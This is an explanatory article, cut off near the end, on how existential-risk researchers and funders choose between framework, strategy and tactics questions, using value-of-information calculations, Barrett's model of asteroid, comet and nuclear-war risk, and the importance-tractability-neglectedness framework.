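# Choosing between broad and specific questions in existential-risk research

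## The levels of research and the choice between them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. A permanent global totalitarian regime would also qualify, even if nobody died in its rise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in early papers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford University in 2005, built a field of study around it before closing in April 2024.

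Researchers have limited time and funders have limited money, so people who want to reduce these risks have to choose which questions to study. Sandberg (2024), who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that how to make this choice was one of the institute's earliest discussions. FHI at first had only three salaried researchers besides the director, so taking up one topic meant leaving another alone. Much of their early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010 the institute began to wind down its work on cognitive enhancement, even though academics and the public were still interested, because its likely effect over the coming years looked minor compared with that of AI or global catastrophes.

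Research questions differ in how directly their answers guide action, as well as in subject. The question of whether people who may live in ten thousand years count as much as people alive today bears on almost every plan for the future, but answering it will not help an official decide whom to call. Working out how to word one clause of a treaty helps an official act but has little bearing on other plans. Anyone choosing where to work between these extremes needs names for the levels in between.

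### Values, strategy and tactics

*A case for strategy research* (2019) proposes names for three levels of research in effective altruism, the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote the paper for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies strategies for reducing existential risk. They compare the levels to a spine. Each level takes the results of the one above and makes them more definite for the one below. "High" and "low" refer only to the distance from action; low-level research can be excellent and important.

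Values research is the top level and is roughly the same as ethics. People who do it ask what is worth valuing and pass down a high-level goal. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might aim to minimise existential risk. Someone who gives moral weight to animals and focuses mainly on the near term might aim to minimise the suffering of farm animals. Rozendal and colleagues point out that people need not agree on values to share a goal, so some disputes at this level make no difference at the levels below.

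Strategy research starts from such a goal. The definition is "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and the product is a plan with several strategic goals inside it. A later post from Convergence Analysis (2020) divides the work into four parts:

- Mapping the space means finding out which actions are available at all and what consequences, including bad ones, they might have.
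- Constructing strategies means combining actions and putting them in order.
- Modelling causality means working out what each combination would lead to.
- Prioritising means choosing between the combinations.

Interactions between options are easy to overlook. Funding doctoral students in biosecurity, recruiting senior scientists to the subject and introducing experts to policymakers may together achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone, and the order in which a funder does them also matters.

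Tactics research studies how to carry out one part of a plan that someone has already chosen, and it produces specific recommendations. The level below it is implementation, a loose term for everything people then do, from changing the minds of key officials to building research capacity. Implementation can even consist of commissioning more research.

Two other classes of research support the levels without being levels themselves. Informing research studies what the world is like and supplies facts to every level. Improvement research makes the other kinds of research better by bringing in methods and models from fields such as economics or the philosophy of science, or by finding considerations that others had missed. A study of how far moral philosophers should rely on intuition would be improvement research for ethics.

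Facts are of limited use without a strategic picture. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of a person who learns of an improved method for writing genes. That person needs some strategic picture to tell whether the news should change anything, and to ask which dangers the method affects and what a good response would be. Rozendal and colleagues also warn that when people skip the strategy level, their tactics rest on unexamined assumptions. One such assumption is that whenever something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it, which can do harm.

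For the choice between broad and specific questions, a coarser division is enough: frameworks, strategy and specific problems. Specific problems correspond to tactics research and the fact-finding that tactical questions require. Strategy is the same in both schemes, except that its most general questions now belong to framework research. Framework research is broader than values research, since it covers the values, concepts (such as existential risk) and general hypotheses that many strategies rest on. It therefore also includes the conceptual side of improvement research.

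### One subject at each level

If we decide to protect humanity's long-term future, we then have to say what losing it would consist of. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, partly because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. An extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so what matters is premature extinction. Clarifying a concept in this way is framework research, and the correction affects every plan built on the concept.

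Once the goal is set, planners have to decide how to divide effort among the risks. Rozendal and colleagues use this as their example of strategy research. The division depends on facts about how large each risk is and how soon it may arrive, so planners need informing research. Sandberg describes one such study, in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humanity. The bound is strong evidence that the risks people create are larger than the natural ones. A planner who accepts this has a reason to move effort from natural hazards to technology.

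The resulting plan might give AI a large share and include the goal of reducing the competitive dynamics around human-level AI, meaning the pressure on rivals to move fast. The tactical question Rozendal and colleagues draw from this goal is how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. That question breaks down into smaller ones about which officials should meet, in what forum and with what agenda, and the lowest level is holding the meetings.

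Whether the question about trust belongs in this plan depends on the answers to the questions above it. If the risk from AI turned out to be small, or if rivalry between these two governments had little to do with it, the question would drop out of the plan, though diplomats would still have good reason to care about trust. Findings at lower levels can also change the levels above. If every attempt to build trust failed, the planners would have to reconsider the goal of reducing competition. The original essay presents the levels mostly as a sequence from top to bottom, and a reader objected to this in the comments. Rozendal replied that he and his co-authors had drawn it that way for clarity and that the real process is "very iterative".

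### Wide relevance and specific advice

Rozendal and colleagues observe that as questions become less direct, moving up the levels, their answers become more widely relevant but lead to less specific advice. A sound argument about how much future generations matter may hold for centuries. It bears on work to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, and on the choice between working on these risks and working on global poverty. A sound answer about trust between Washington and Beijing concerns only one relationship and one technology, and a change of government could make it obsolete, but an official could act on it next month.

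As a rough rule, the value of an answer depends on how many decisions it bears on, how much it improves each of them, and how likely people are to act on it. A higher-level question usually bears on more decisions, but people are less likely to act on the answer. Which effect is larger varies from question to question, so classifying questions by level can't settle it.

The levels of research also differ in how easily researchers can check their work. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* (2026), a review from a career-advice organisation, warns that researchers on very general questions about the future often cannot test their conclusions, because the systems and political conditions they theorise about do not exist yet. It suggests that newcomers consider working for a time in a more concrete field, such as AI governance, where they will find out sooner whether their work is good.

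The level of a research question is distinct from its breadth. Convergence Analysis's list of "crucial questions" for people concerned with the long-term future includes the smallest population that would have enough genetic diversity for humanity to recover. That is a narrow question for a population biologist, but it falls under the question of how likely a collapse of civilisation is to end in extinction, which in turn affects how to divide spending between preventing disasters and recovering from them. A researcher who prefers small, well-defined problems can therefore contribute to strategy as well as tactics.

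The boundaries between the levels are gradual, because every strategy consists of actions and every action consists of smaller steps. Convergence Analysis gives the example of recruiting AI safety researchers. One can compare email with contact in person, then narrow the second option to an established researcher talking to doctoral students in machine learning, then decide what that researcher should talk about. Each stage has the same four parts as strategy research, on a smaller scale. The label also depends on the starting goal. A detailed study of a single risk can count as tactics within a plan for all risks, or as strategy for that one domain.

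One project can also belong to several classes. Research on how to design prudent national AI policies answers a tactical question and gives strategists information they need. For this reason Rozendal and colleagues prefer a broad definition of strategy research, which counts any fact-finding or improvement of methods done for the sake of strategy. A narrow definition would count only the construction of strategies. Under the broad definition, much of the additional strategy research they argue for would be ordinary empirical study, which people who favour specific questions also want.

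### Related terms

Organisations use different names for research at the upper levels. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect the long-term future. According to the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry, it includes testing general hypotheses and developing concepts, and is more abstract than cause prioritisation usually is. It therefore spans framework research and the upper part of strategy research. Sandberg describes it as the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. He compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down.

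"Cause prioritisation" and "global priorities research" both mean comparing problems, or approaches to a single problem, by how much good a person could do. Rozendal and colleagues found people using the two terms interchangeably. In their scheme, comparisons between causes overlap with values research, and comparisons within a cause overlap with strategy research. 80,000 Hours treats macrostrategy and global priorities research as overlapping heavily and says there is no agreed term for the whole area.

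### Ways of choosing

People have defended five ways of choosing among these levels. Decision theorists would compare questions by the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer beforehand should improve a decision. A second approach favors the problem with the greatest leverage and the fewest people already working on it. Rozendal and colleagues argue that, at the current stage of existential-risk research, an extra year or an extra grant does the most good in strategy research. Their critics expect more from specific questions, grounded in data or in close knowledge of particular institutions. Others would choose according to a researcher's own fit and the needs of a young field. In a similar spirit, Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead of looking for the single best problem.

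Much of the disagreement between them is about three points. The first is whether anyone can tell in advance how much an answer would change what people do. The second is how many discoveries strategy research has made so far, and whether it can make the remaining ones. The third is how much time is left before the important decisions, and which questions can wait for later researchers or more capable AI.

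## Choosing by the value of information

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, gave a simple example of the value of information in a newsletter. It followed a workshop at Yale University on how to spend $10 billion to make war between the great powers less likely. The participants discussed many projects, but the newsletter's writer thought the best idea might be a research agenda, and proposed spending at least a few hundred thousand dollars on research before committing the rest. Research costing $300,000 would use 0.003% of the budget, so it would pay for itself if it made the remaining money 0.003% more effective.

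Decision analysts quantify this kind of judgement by calculating the value of information. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised the calculation in the 1960s, and it is now well established in health economics. It applies to both broad and specific questions.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose a planner must pick one option, d, from several, and the outcome depends on facts, θ, that she does not know. Write U(d, θ) for the amount of risk that option d removes if the facts are θ. Without further research, the best she can do is to average U over everything that θ might be and pick the option with the highest average. If she could learn θ first, she would pick the best option for the facts as they are. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between these two results:

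EVPI = E[ max U(d, θ) ] − max E[ U(d, θ) ]

E is the average over the planner's uncertainty, and "max" means choosing the best option. She chooses after learning the facts in the first term and before learning them in the second.

Real studies leave some uncertainty. A study produces a result, x, which makes some values of θ more probable and others less so, and the planner then picks the best option given x. The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) averages over the results that the study might produce:

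EVII = E[ max E[ U(d, θ) | x ] ] − max E[ U(d, θ) ]

A worked example in the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, shows how to calculate what a forecast is worth. An investor can pay an economist, who is sometimes wrong, to predict whether the market will go up, stay flat or go down. The investor uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities after each prediction. After a prediction of "up", for instance, the chance that the market rises is 0.82. The best investment after that prediction has an expected payoff of 1,164, which the investor multiplies by 0.485, the chance that the economist will predict "up". The investor then adds the same products for "flat" and "down" and subtracts the expected payoff of the best choice without a forecast. The result is the most that the forecast is worth.

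In health research, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes "partial perfect information", which means learning one unknown exactly while the others stay uncertain, from "sample information", which means collecting a particular dataset of a particular size. The value of partial perfect information helps in choosing between research questions because it is the most that further research on each unknown could be worth. In *Value of Information*, a paper on combining evidence from many studies, the "decision" can also be the choice of a best estimate for a quantity, with the size of the likely error as the loss to reduce. A scientist who only wants to know a number more precisely can therefore use the same method as an official choosing a policy.

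Information can never have a negative value in these formulas, because the planner can ignore it, but its value can be zero. If the same option comes out best after every possible result of a study, she will choose that option regardless, and averaging over the results gives the figure she started with. Information that cannot change a decision is therefore worth nothing to that decision, however surprising it is. The fossil-record estimate of natural extinction risk, which Sandberg describes, would be worthless in this sense to a funder who had already put all her money into AI and pandemics and would have left it there regardless of the estimate. It would be worth a great deal to someone about to pay for a defence against supervolcanoes.

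### A strategy study and a tactics study

A hypothetical example shows how the calculation applies to different levels of research. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes. Programme A would reduce existential risk by 0.10 percentage points on average. Programme B has a 30% chance of reducing it by 0.30 points and otherwise has no effect, so its average reduction is 0.09 points. Without more research, the foundation would choose A.

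If a strategy study could settle whether B works, the foundation would choose B in the 30% of cases where it works and A in the other 70%, for an average of 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.16. Perfect information about B is therefore worth 0.06, more than half of what A achieves.

Suppose instead that the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. It will favour B with probability 0.38, made up of 0.24 from cases where B works and 0.14 from cases where it doesn't. After a favourable result, the chance that B works is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, and B's average rises to 0.19, well above A's. After an unfavourable result, the chance falls to about 10% and the foundation stays with A. The overall average is 0.134, so the study is worth 0.034. The 20% error rate removes more than two-fifths of the value of perfect information.

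The study's value falls quickly as its accuracy drops, reaching zero at about 54%, which is still slightly better than a coin toss. B needs a one-in-three chance of working to match A, and a favourable result from so weak a study raises B's chance no higher than that. On broad questions about the future, researchers would often be glad to be right 60% of the time, and a study with that accuracy would be worth 0.008 here.

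A tactics study would take the choice of A as given and look for a better way to carry A out. If it has an even chance of finding an improvement that adds 0.02, it is worth 0.01. The rule about unchanged decisions still holds, because the improved version of A is a new option and the foundation switches to it. If the two studies cost the same and the foundation acts on whatever it learns, the strategy study is worth more than three times as much as the tactics study.

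The foundation could also commission both studies. Together they are worth 0.040, less than the 0.044 sum of their separate values, because improving A is useless if the foundation moves to B. If the foundation does the strategy study first, it can skip the tactics study and save its cost in the 38% of cases where it drops A. This is a small formal version of the argument for doing strategy research first, though it holds only if there is time to do the studies one after the other.

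In other cases two studies are worth more together than apart. A hypothetical programme C removes 0.20 if two independent conditions both hold, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding. Learning that one holds raises C's average from 0.05 to 0.10, which only ties with A, so a study of either condition alone is worth nothing. Studying both has a one in four chance of showing that C would remove 0.20, so the pair of studies is worth 0.025. A funder who judged each proposal on its own would reject both. Strategies for reducing existential risk often depend on several conditions, which is a reason to assess research programmes as well as single projects.

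### Uptake

These values assume that the foundation acts on what it learns. Uptake is the chance that someone able to act on a research result does so. If people who ignore a result carry on as before, a study's value is proportional to its uptake, so a strategy study worth 0.034 with full uptake is worth 0.017 at 50% uptake. If the people running A are certain to adopt a tactical improvement, the tactics study is worth its full 0.01, and the strategy study is worth more only if its uptake exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.034, or about 29%. If the chance that they adopt the improvement is only 60%, the strategy study is worth more once its uptake exceeds about 18%.

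The strategy study has value only when the result favours B and the foundation drops the programme it had chosen, so its value depends on the foundation's willingness to act on unwelcome results. A foundation that readily accepts studies supporting its present programme and finds reasons to doubt the others could report high uptake overall while getting nothing from the research. The tactics study's results are much easier to act on, since nobody has to give up A.

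Money spent on research might do more good if it went into getting people to act on what they already know. Fenwick and colleagues, working in health economics, were the first to compare these two uses, according to the 2024 review *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*. They compare four situations, which combine current or perfect information with current or perfect implementation. In the foundation's case, suppose that officials carry out whichever programme looks best only half of the time and otherwise do nothing. A then removes an average of 0.05. Perfect information about B would raise this average to 0.08, but perfect implementation would raise it to 0.10 without any new research.

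The timing of uptake also matters. Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020), in *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, separate the health patients lose to slow, low and delayed adoption of a good treatment, so that a health service can see where improving adoption would help most. A single percentage for uptake does not show these differences. If the foundation acts on a strategy study five years after reading it, whether that counts as uptake depends on what B could still achieve by then.

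### A framework study

A could lower the risk by 0.10 on average and still have some chance of raising it, which the comparison so far has ignored. Suppose there is a 95% chance that A lowers the risk by 0.12 and a 5% chance that the idea behind it is mistaken and it raises the risk by 0.28. The average reduction is still 0.95 × 0.12 − 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.10, so the foundation still prefers A to B.

A framework study might examine the concepts and general hypotheses behind A, with, say, a 20% chance of exposing the mistake if there is one. The chance that the mistake exists and the study exposes it is then 1%. In that case the foundation moves to B and gets an average of 0.09 instead of −0.28, a gain of 0.37, so the study is worth 0.0037. That is about a third of the value of the tactics study and a ninth of the value of the strategy study. Even if the framework study were certain to expose the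 mistake, it would be worth only 0.0185.

This calculation covers only one decision, but framework results usually affect many. If the same mistaken idea lay behind three such decisions, the framework study would be worth slightly more than the tactics study, and if it lay behind ten, slightly more than the strategy study. This assumes that the result is worth the same for each decision and that every decision-maker uses it. A narrower question will usually be better for a foundation choosing one programme, but may not be for an institute whose readers run dozens.

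More doubt about A does not always make the framework study more valuable. If the chance of harm were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, A would average 0.08 and the foundation would choose B without a study. A study that looked for the mistake and didn't find it would lower the chance of harm only to about 8%, leaving A at 0.087, still below B. That study would be worth nothing, because the foundation would choose B whether or not it found the mistake. A study that could settle the question completely would be worth 0.027, because it could show A to be the better choice. A study's value therefore depends on how close the options are and whether its findings could reverse their order, so a serious worry is not by itself a reason to commission one.

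### Barrett's model of asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the method to real hazards. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation at a global scale, a wider class than existential risk. Analysts usually put a money value on each option's outcome, but the published estimates Barrett found for the value of preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity. He therefore compared options by cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. He counted every catastrophe above a set threshold as equally bad, so the unknown value of preventing one cancelled out.

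His formula follows from a break-even condition. He assumes that a funder should keep buying research until its cost drags the cost-effectiveness of the best option after research down to that of the best option before it. Let C₀ and R₀ be the cost and the risk reduction of the option that looks best before the research, and C₁ and R₁ those of the option that is best afterwards. In this simplified notation the value of perfect information is:

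EVPI = E[ C₀ × (R₁ ÷ R₀) − C₁ ]

If the funder would have spent $10 million to remove one unit of risk, and research identifies an option that removes three units for the same money, the research is worth $10 million × 3 − $10 million = $20 million. If the research cost that much, the funder would pay $30 million in total for three units, which is still $10 million per unit.

The model covers asteroids, damocloids and nuclear war. Barrett assumes that asteroids at least one kilometre across strike about once in 300,000 years, that astronomers have yet to discover 15% of the bright ones, and that those already discovered pose negligible risk. Damocloids are dark objects, thought to be extinct comets, that current surveys may miss until they are on course for the Earth. He assumes they strike at anywhere from zero to four times the full asteroid rate. Both rates are uncertain by a further factor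 of about two. In the model, the annual probability of a nuclear war large enough to count as a global catastrophe is most likely 1 in 10,000 but could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

He compares two measures against these hazards. Tracking and redirecting asteroids costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion, and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from bright asteroids but none of the risk from comets. Buying a year's food for seven billion people, at about 70 cents per person per day, costs $1,800 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from each of the three hazards. He counts the full purchase price, although he notes that people could eat the food as newer supplies replaced it. He then runs 10,000 simulations, each drawing random values from these ranges.

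| | Asteroids and comets only | Nuclear war included |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Average reduction in annual probability per dollar, asteroid tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Average reduction in annual probability per dollar, food stockpile | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Chance that asteroid tracking is the more cost-effective | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the food stockpile is the more cost-effective | 0.001 | 0.8 |
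| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

When the model leaves out nuclear war, tracking is about twenty times as cost-effective as the food stockpile. When nuclear war is included, the stockpile is more than twice as cost-effective as tracking, because the same food would help survivors of a war as well as survivors of an impact. A specialist comparing defences against asteroids and comets would be right, within that subject, to recommend tracking, but only someone considering several hazards would see the case for food. Barrett concludes that assessments should cover all the major risks together, and observes that most research up to then had dealt with one at a time.

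The reversal depends heavily on a rough estimate of the probability of nuclear war. With the model's other inputs at their averages, the stockpile is a better choice than tracking only if the annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war exceeds about 1.3 in 10,000. The model's most likely value, 1 in 10,000, is below that threshold. The stockpile still comes out ahead because the comparison uses the average, which a long upper tail raises to about 3.7 in 10,000. A better estimate of the probability of nuclear war could therefore change the decision, while a better estimate of the number of bright asteroids probably could not. It took a broad comparison to identify this specific empirical question as the valuable one.

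Barrett calls the model notional and lists many of its simplifications. It treats hazards as independent, so a war does not make a later impact harder to survive, and it holds probabilities constant over time. The asteroid figures leave out later surveys, which have often lowered the estimates. He sets no limit on the budget and assumes a single funder, or several who coordinate, although he concedes that reducing these risks is not the main purpose of any very well-funded actor. Agencies such as NASA are each responsible for one hazard and have other aims. If NASA learned that grain was a better buy than telescopes, it could not buy the grain, so uptake of such a finding would be low.

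### Whether the formula fits the standard result

Barrett says that, under his formula, research can have positive value even when it leaves the best option unchanged, provided it is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. This conflicts with the standard result that information is valuable only if it could change a decision. If a funder would pay for asteroid tracking anyway, learning exactly how much risk it removes doesn't reduce the risk any further.

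When the best option stays the same, the formula gives the research a positive value only if the values before and after it come from separate random draws. Barrett used the same draw for both in his simulations, so in this case R₁ ÷ R₀ is 1, C₁ equals C₀, and the value is zero, as it should be. Suppose instead that the draws are separate, and that tracking removes either one unit of risk or three, with equal chances. The four possible ratios of one draw to the other are 1, 1, 3 and ⅓, and their average is 1.33. The formula would then value the research at a third of the cost of tracking, although no decision had changed and neither draw was better on average. This happens because the formula averages ratios, and the ratio of 3 raises the average more than the ratio of ⅓ lowers it.

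The $400 million figure is a separate problem. It must come entirely from the 1 in 1,000 draws in which tracking is not the best option, so research is worth about $400 billion on average in those draws. The value is so large because, under Barrett's rule, the funder buys whichever measure has the best ratio, whatever its total cost. When the stockpile has the better ratio by even a modest margin, the funder's spending rises from $7.5 billion to $1,800 billion, and a modest percentage of the larger sum is a very large research budget.

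Most funders have a fixed budget, which makes perfect information worth much less to them. Suppose the budget is $7.5 billion and a partial stockpile of food would give a proportionate benefit. Even with the values in Barrett's ranges that most favour food, spending $7.5 billion on it would lower the annual probability of catastrophe by only about one in ten million. At tracking's average risk reduction per dollar, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that benefit is worth less than $3 million. Perfect information is therefore worth less than a hundredth of the published figure, as one would expect when a single option is almost certain to be best.

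The same effect distorts the comparison between the two versions of the model. Adding nuclear war makes research 200 times as likely to reverse the choice, raising the chance from 0.001 to 0.2, but the value of information rises only fivefold, from $400 million to $2 billion. The option that research might show to be better is now the cheap one, so each reversal is worth about $10 billion on average instead of $400 billion. The increase in the value of information is therefore a poor guide to how much more useful research becomes when the comparison includes more hazards. The chance of a reversal is a better guide, and it supports Barrett's argument for breadth more strongly than his dollar figures do.

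Barrett's derivation also contains a doubtful step. It first equates ratios of averages, then replaces them with an average of ratios, on the ground that the operations are linear. Division is not linear, so the two can give different answers. Keeping the ratio of averages, while still letting the funder pick the best measure in each draw, would put the value of research on asteroids and comets more than $1 billion below zero. That is impossible, because the funder is free to ignore the information. Analysts can avoid these difficulties by fixing the budget, measuring the risk that each option removes within it, and applying the standard formula. With a fixed budget, the value of information is in units of risk, so analysts can still decline to put a price on civilisation, as Barrett sensibly does.

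He suggests starting with a broad but shallow model that covers all the main risks and ways of reducing them, with rough ranges for every quantity, and then adding detail wherever the value of information is highest. This advice does not depend on the disputed formula. Baum and Barrett (2018) followed it up in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* by proposing to assess all such risks together. Under this plan, a funder first pays for a little strategy research, then uses it to pick the specific questions that deserve most of the money.

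### What the method needs

Health researchers have much firmer inputs for these calculations. The 2026 *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* helps people who run clinical trials decide which ways of retaining participants need more study. One of its examples is information leaflets revised after testing on readers. Two randomised studies suggest that the revised leaflets slightly reduce retention (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.09). Across 5,000 simulated combinations of effect and baseline retention, trials using the revised leaflets would keep about 20 fewer participants per thousand. On that evidence, a trial manager should stay with the standard leaflets.

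In a third of the simulations, though, the revised leaflets do better, and further research could show that they are in fact better. The value of more research is about 11 participants per thousand, well above the median of 3.72 for all the retention strategies in the guidance. As in the foundation's choice between A and B, an option that looks worse on average has a fair chance of being better. But here the range of possible effects comes from randomised studies, and another such study can narrow it.

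Because nobody can run trials on extinction, the chance that programme B works, the accuracy of the strategy study and the uptake of its results would all be matters of judgement, and modest changes in them can reverse the ranking of the studies. If the strategy study is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, the tactics study is worth more even with full uptake of both. Whether people can estimate such figures in advance is an empirical question. A planner who doubts the estimates can still work out how high the accuracy or uptake would have to be for a study to rank first, and then judge only whether the true figure is likely to be higher.

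A harder limit is that the calculation leaves out possibilities nobody has put into the model. In Barrett's example, the best measure changed when he added nuclear war to the list of hazards, before any simulated research took place. His value of information covers only uncertainties already on the list, so it omits the benefit of adding to it. Much framework and strategy research tries to add to such lists by looking for options and dangers that planners have missed. In the invented case, the framework study had a positive value because the foundation already saw a 5% chance that A was harmful. If the foundation had never considered this, it would have put the chance at zero, and the formula would have given the study a value of zero.

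## Choosing by the most neglected high-leverage problem

To calculate the value of information, a planner needs a decision and a list of options, but many people who want to reduce existential risk are still asking which problem to work on. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University compared this search to looking for gold in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*. Most places have almost no gold and a few have rich seams, and he thinks opportunities to do good are distributed just as unevenly. Estimates for health programmes in developing countries support this view, with the best group about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst.

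If problems differ this much, the choice of problem may matter more than anything else a researcher decides. The best problems would also be hard to find by trial and error, because a handful of trials would probably miss them. Even a problem that is better than 90% of the others may be a disappointing choice, since most of the value may lie in the top 1%. The resulting advice is to find and work on the problem where one more person or dollar does the most good, whether the question is broad or specific.

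### Three ratios

Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, trace it to a post Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell in 2014. At first people used the three factors as informal criteria. Late in 2014 Cotton-Barratt gave them exact definitions, as ratios that multiply to the quantity a donor cares about:

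good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is large when few resources already go to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a larger percentage increase.

Suppose two problems are equally tractable. Solving the first completely would lower existential risk by 1 percentage point, and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Solving the second completely would lower the risk by 0.2 points, but the world spends only $2 million a year on it.

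| | Large problem | Small problem |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Risk removed by solving 1% of it | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a 1% increase | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Risk removed by an extra $20,000 | 0.00002 points | 0.0002 points |

The small problem is a fifth as important but fifty times as neglected, so the extra money does ten times as much good there.

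80,000 Hours would consider a tenfold advantage a close call. Its paper *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. The large problem would score about 26 and the small one about 28. 80,000 Hours treats any gap of three points or fewer as close and is reasonably confident only from four points, a hundredfold difference. It also doubts the largest gaps, such as scores implying that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another, because the future is so unpredictable that work on an unpromising problem may turn out useful in ways nobody foresaw.

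*Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms of the formula cancel, so they add nothing to the plain ratio of good done to dollars. The formula also breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. The algebra is correct. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* similarly notes that the identity holds whatever the returns to further work are, so we can't learn those returns from the identity alone. Splitting the ratio helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They usually are if tractability stays about the same as a field grows, but that is itself an assumption about returns.

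### Diminishing returns

The assumption is that people solve the easiest parts of a problem first, so each further dollar achieves less. In the simplest version, progress is proportional to the logarithm of the resources spent, so every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. An extra dollar then achieves an amount proportional to 1 ÷ W, where W is the total spent so far, which is exactly how the formula treats neglectedness.

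Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gives some evidence that whole fields have logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that the easy discoveries running out may be only part of the reason. He also applies the rule to medical research. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months.

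He expects the rule to fail at the very start and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. The difference matters for existential risk because the field is young. With square-root returns, an extra dollar in a field with a hundredth of the resources achieves ten times as much as a dollar in the larger field, while the formula with constant tractability gives a hundred times.

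Returns can also be constant, meaning that each dollar achieves the same amount regardless of how much has already been spent. In that case, a small budget is no reason to add to it. MacAskill and colleagues therefore suggest replacing neglectedness with leverage, which they define as the progress from the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit over the whole problem. If a full solution costs $1 billion, an average $1 million solves 0.1% of the problem. If the next $1 million would solve 1%, leverage is ten. When returns are constant, leverage is one at any level of spending.

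Some work achieves little until it passes a threshold. According to the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry, Saulius Šimčikas argued in 2020 that a cause can be too neglected, because starting work on a very new one has set-up costs. Feng thinks that most returns, including those from solar energy, follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. In research, early workers may have to define terms and train colleagues before anyone gets results. Small donors also face a threshold, according to *Concave and convex altruism*, because the cost of finding out where to give takes up a larger share of a small gift than of a large one. This is one reason for donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it all goes.

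Other problems are neglected because they look hopeless. 80,000 Hours says that almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet very few institutes study how to prevent its causes. Many scientists think the problem is too hard. Much general biomedical research also bears on ageing, so direct spending understates the total work on it. A small budget is a better sign of opportunity when others have a bad reason for avoiding the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks one such reason is that most people give little weight to future generations, so anyone who gives them more weight should find good opportunities that others have left.

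Even a correct ranking can lead people to the wrong problem if many follow it at once. In the numerical example, assuming logarithmic returns, the small problem is the better choice until spending on it reaches $20 million a year. Eighteen donors adding $1 million each would eliminate its advantage. If thirty read the same ranking and gave without consulting one another, the last twelve would have done better elsewhere. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the first prospector should go to the site with a little gold near the surface, and the next ten to the site with a lot of gold deep down. 80,000 Hours therefore advises groups to work out a good way to divide people between problems and to ask who is relatively best at what. Dafoe similarly advises against looking for the single best problem.

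The way an analyst defines a problem can also change the ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria does above global health, because an analyst can pick out the most promising part of a field. The same thing happens when comparing research questions. Hardly anyone works on the wording of a particular treaty clause, while hundreds of people work on AI governance, but the clause matters only as part of that larger effort. A fair comparison would be between the best specific question and the best strategic one, and would measure importance and existing effort for the same piece of work.

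### A review of AI safety

Michael Dickens used this approach in a landscape review of AI safety that appears to date from 2025. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned him to survey the field and find neglected projects. Its summary describes a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens describes a narrower search, in which he chose two areas early on and looked for projects within them. One was advocacy about existential risk from AI. The other was making transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society radically, go well for animals.

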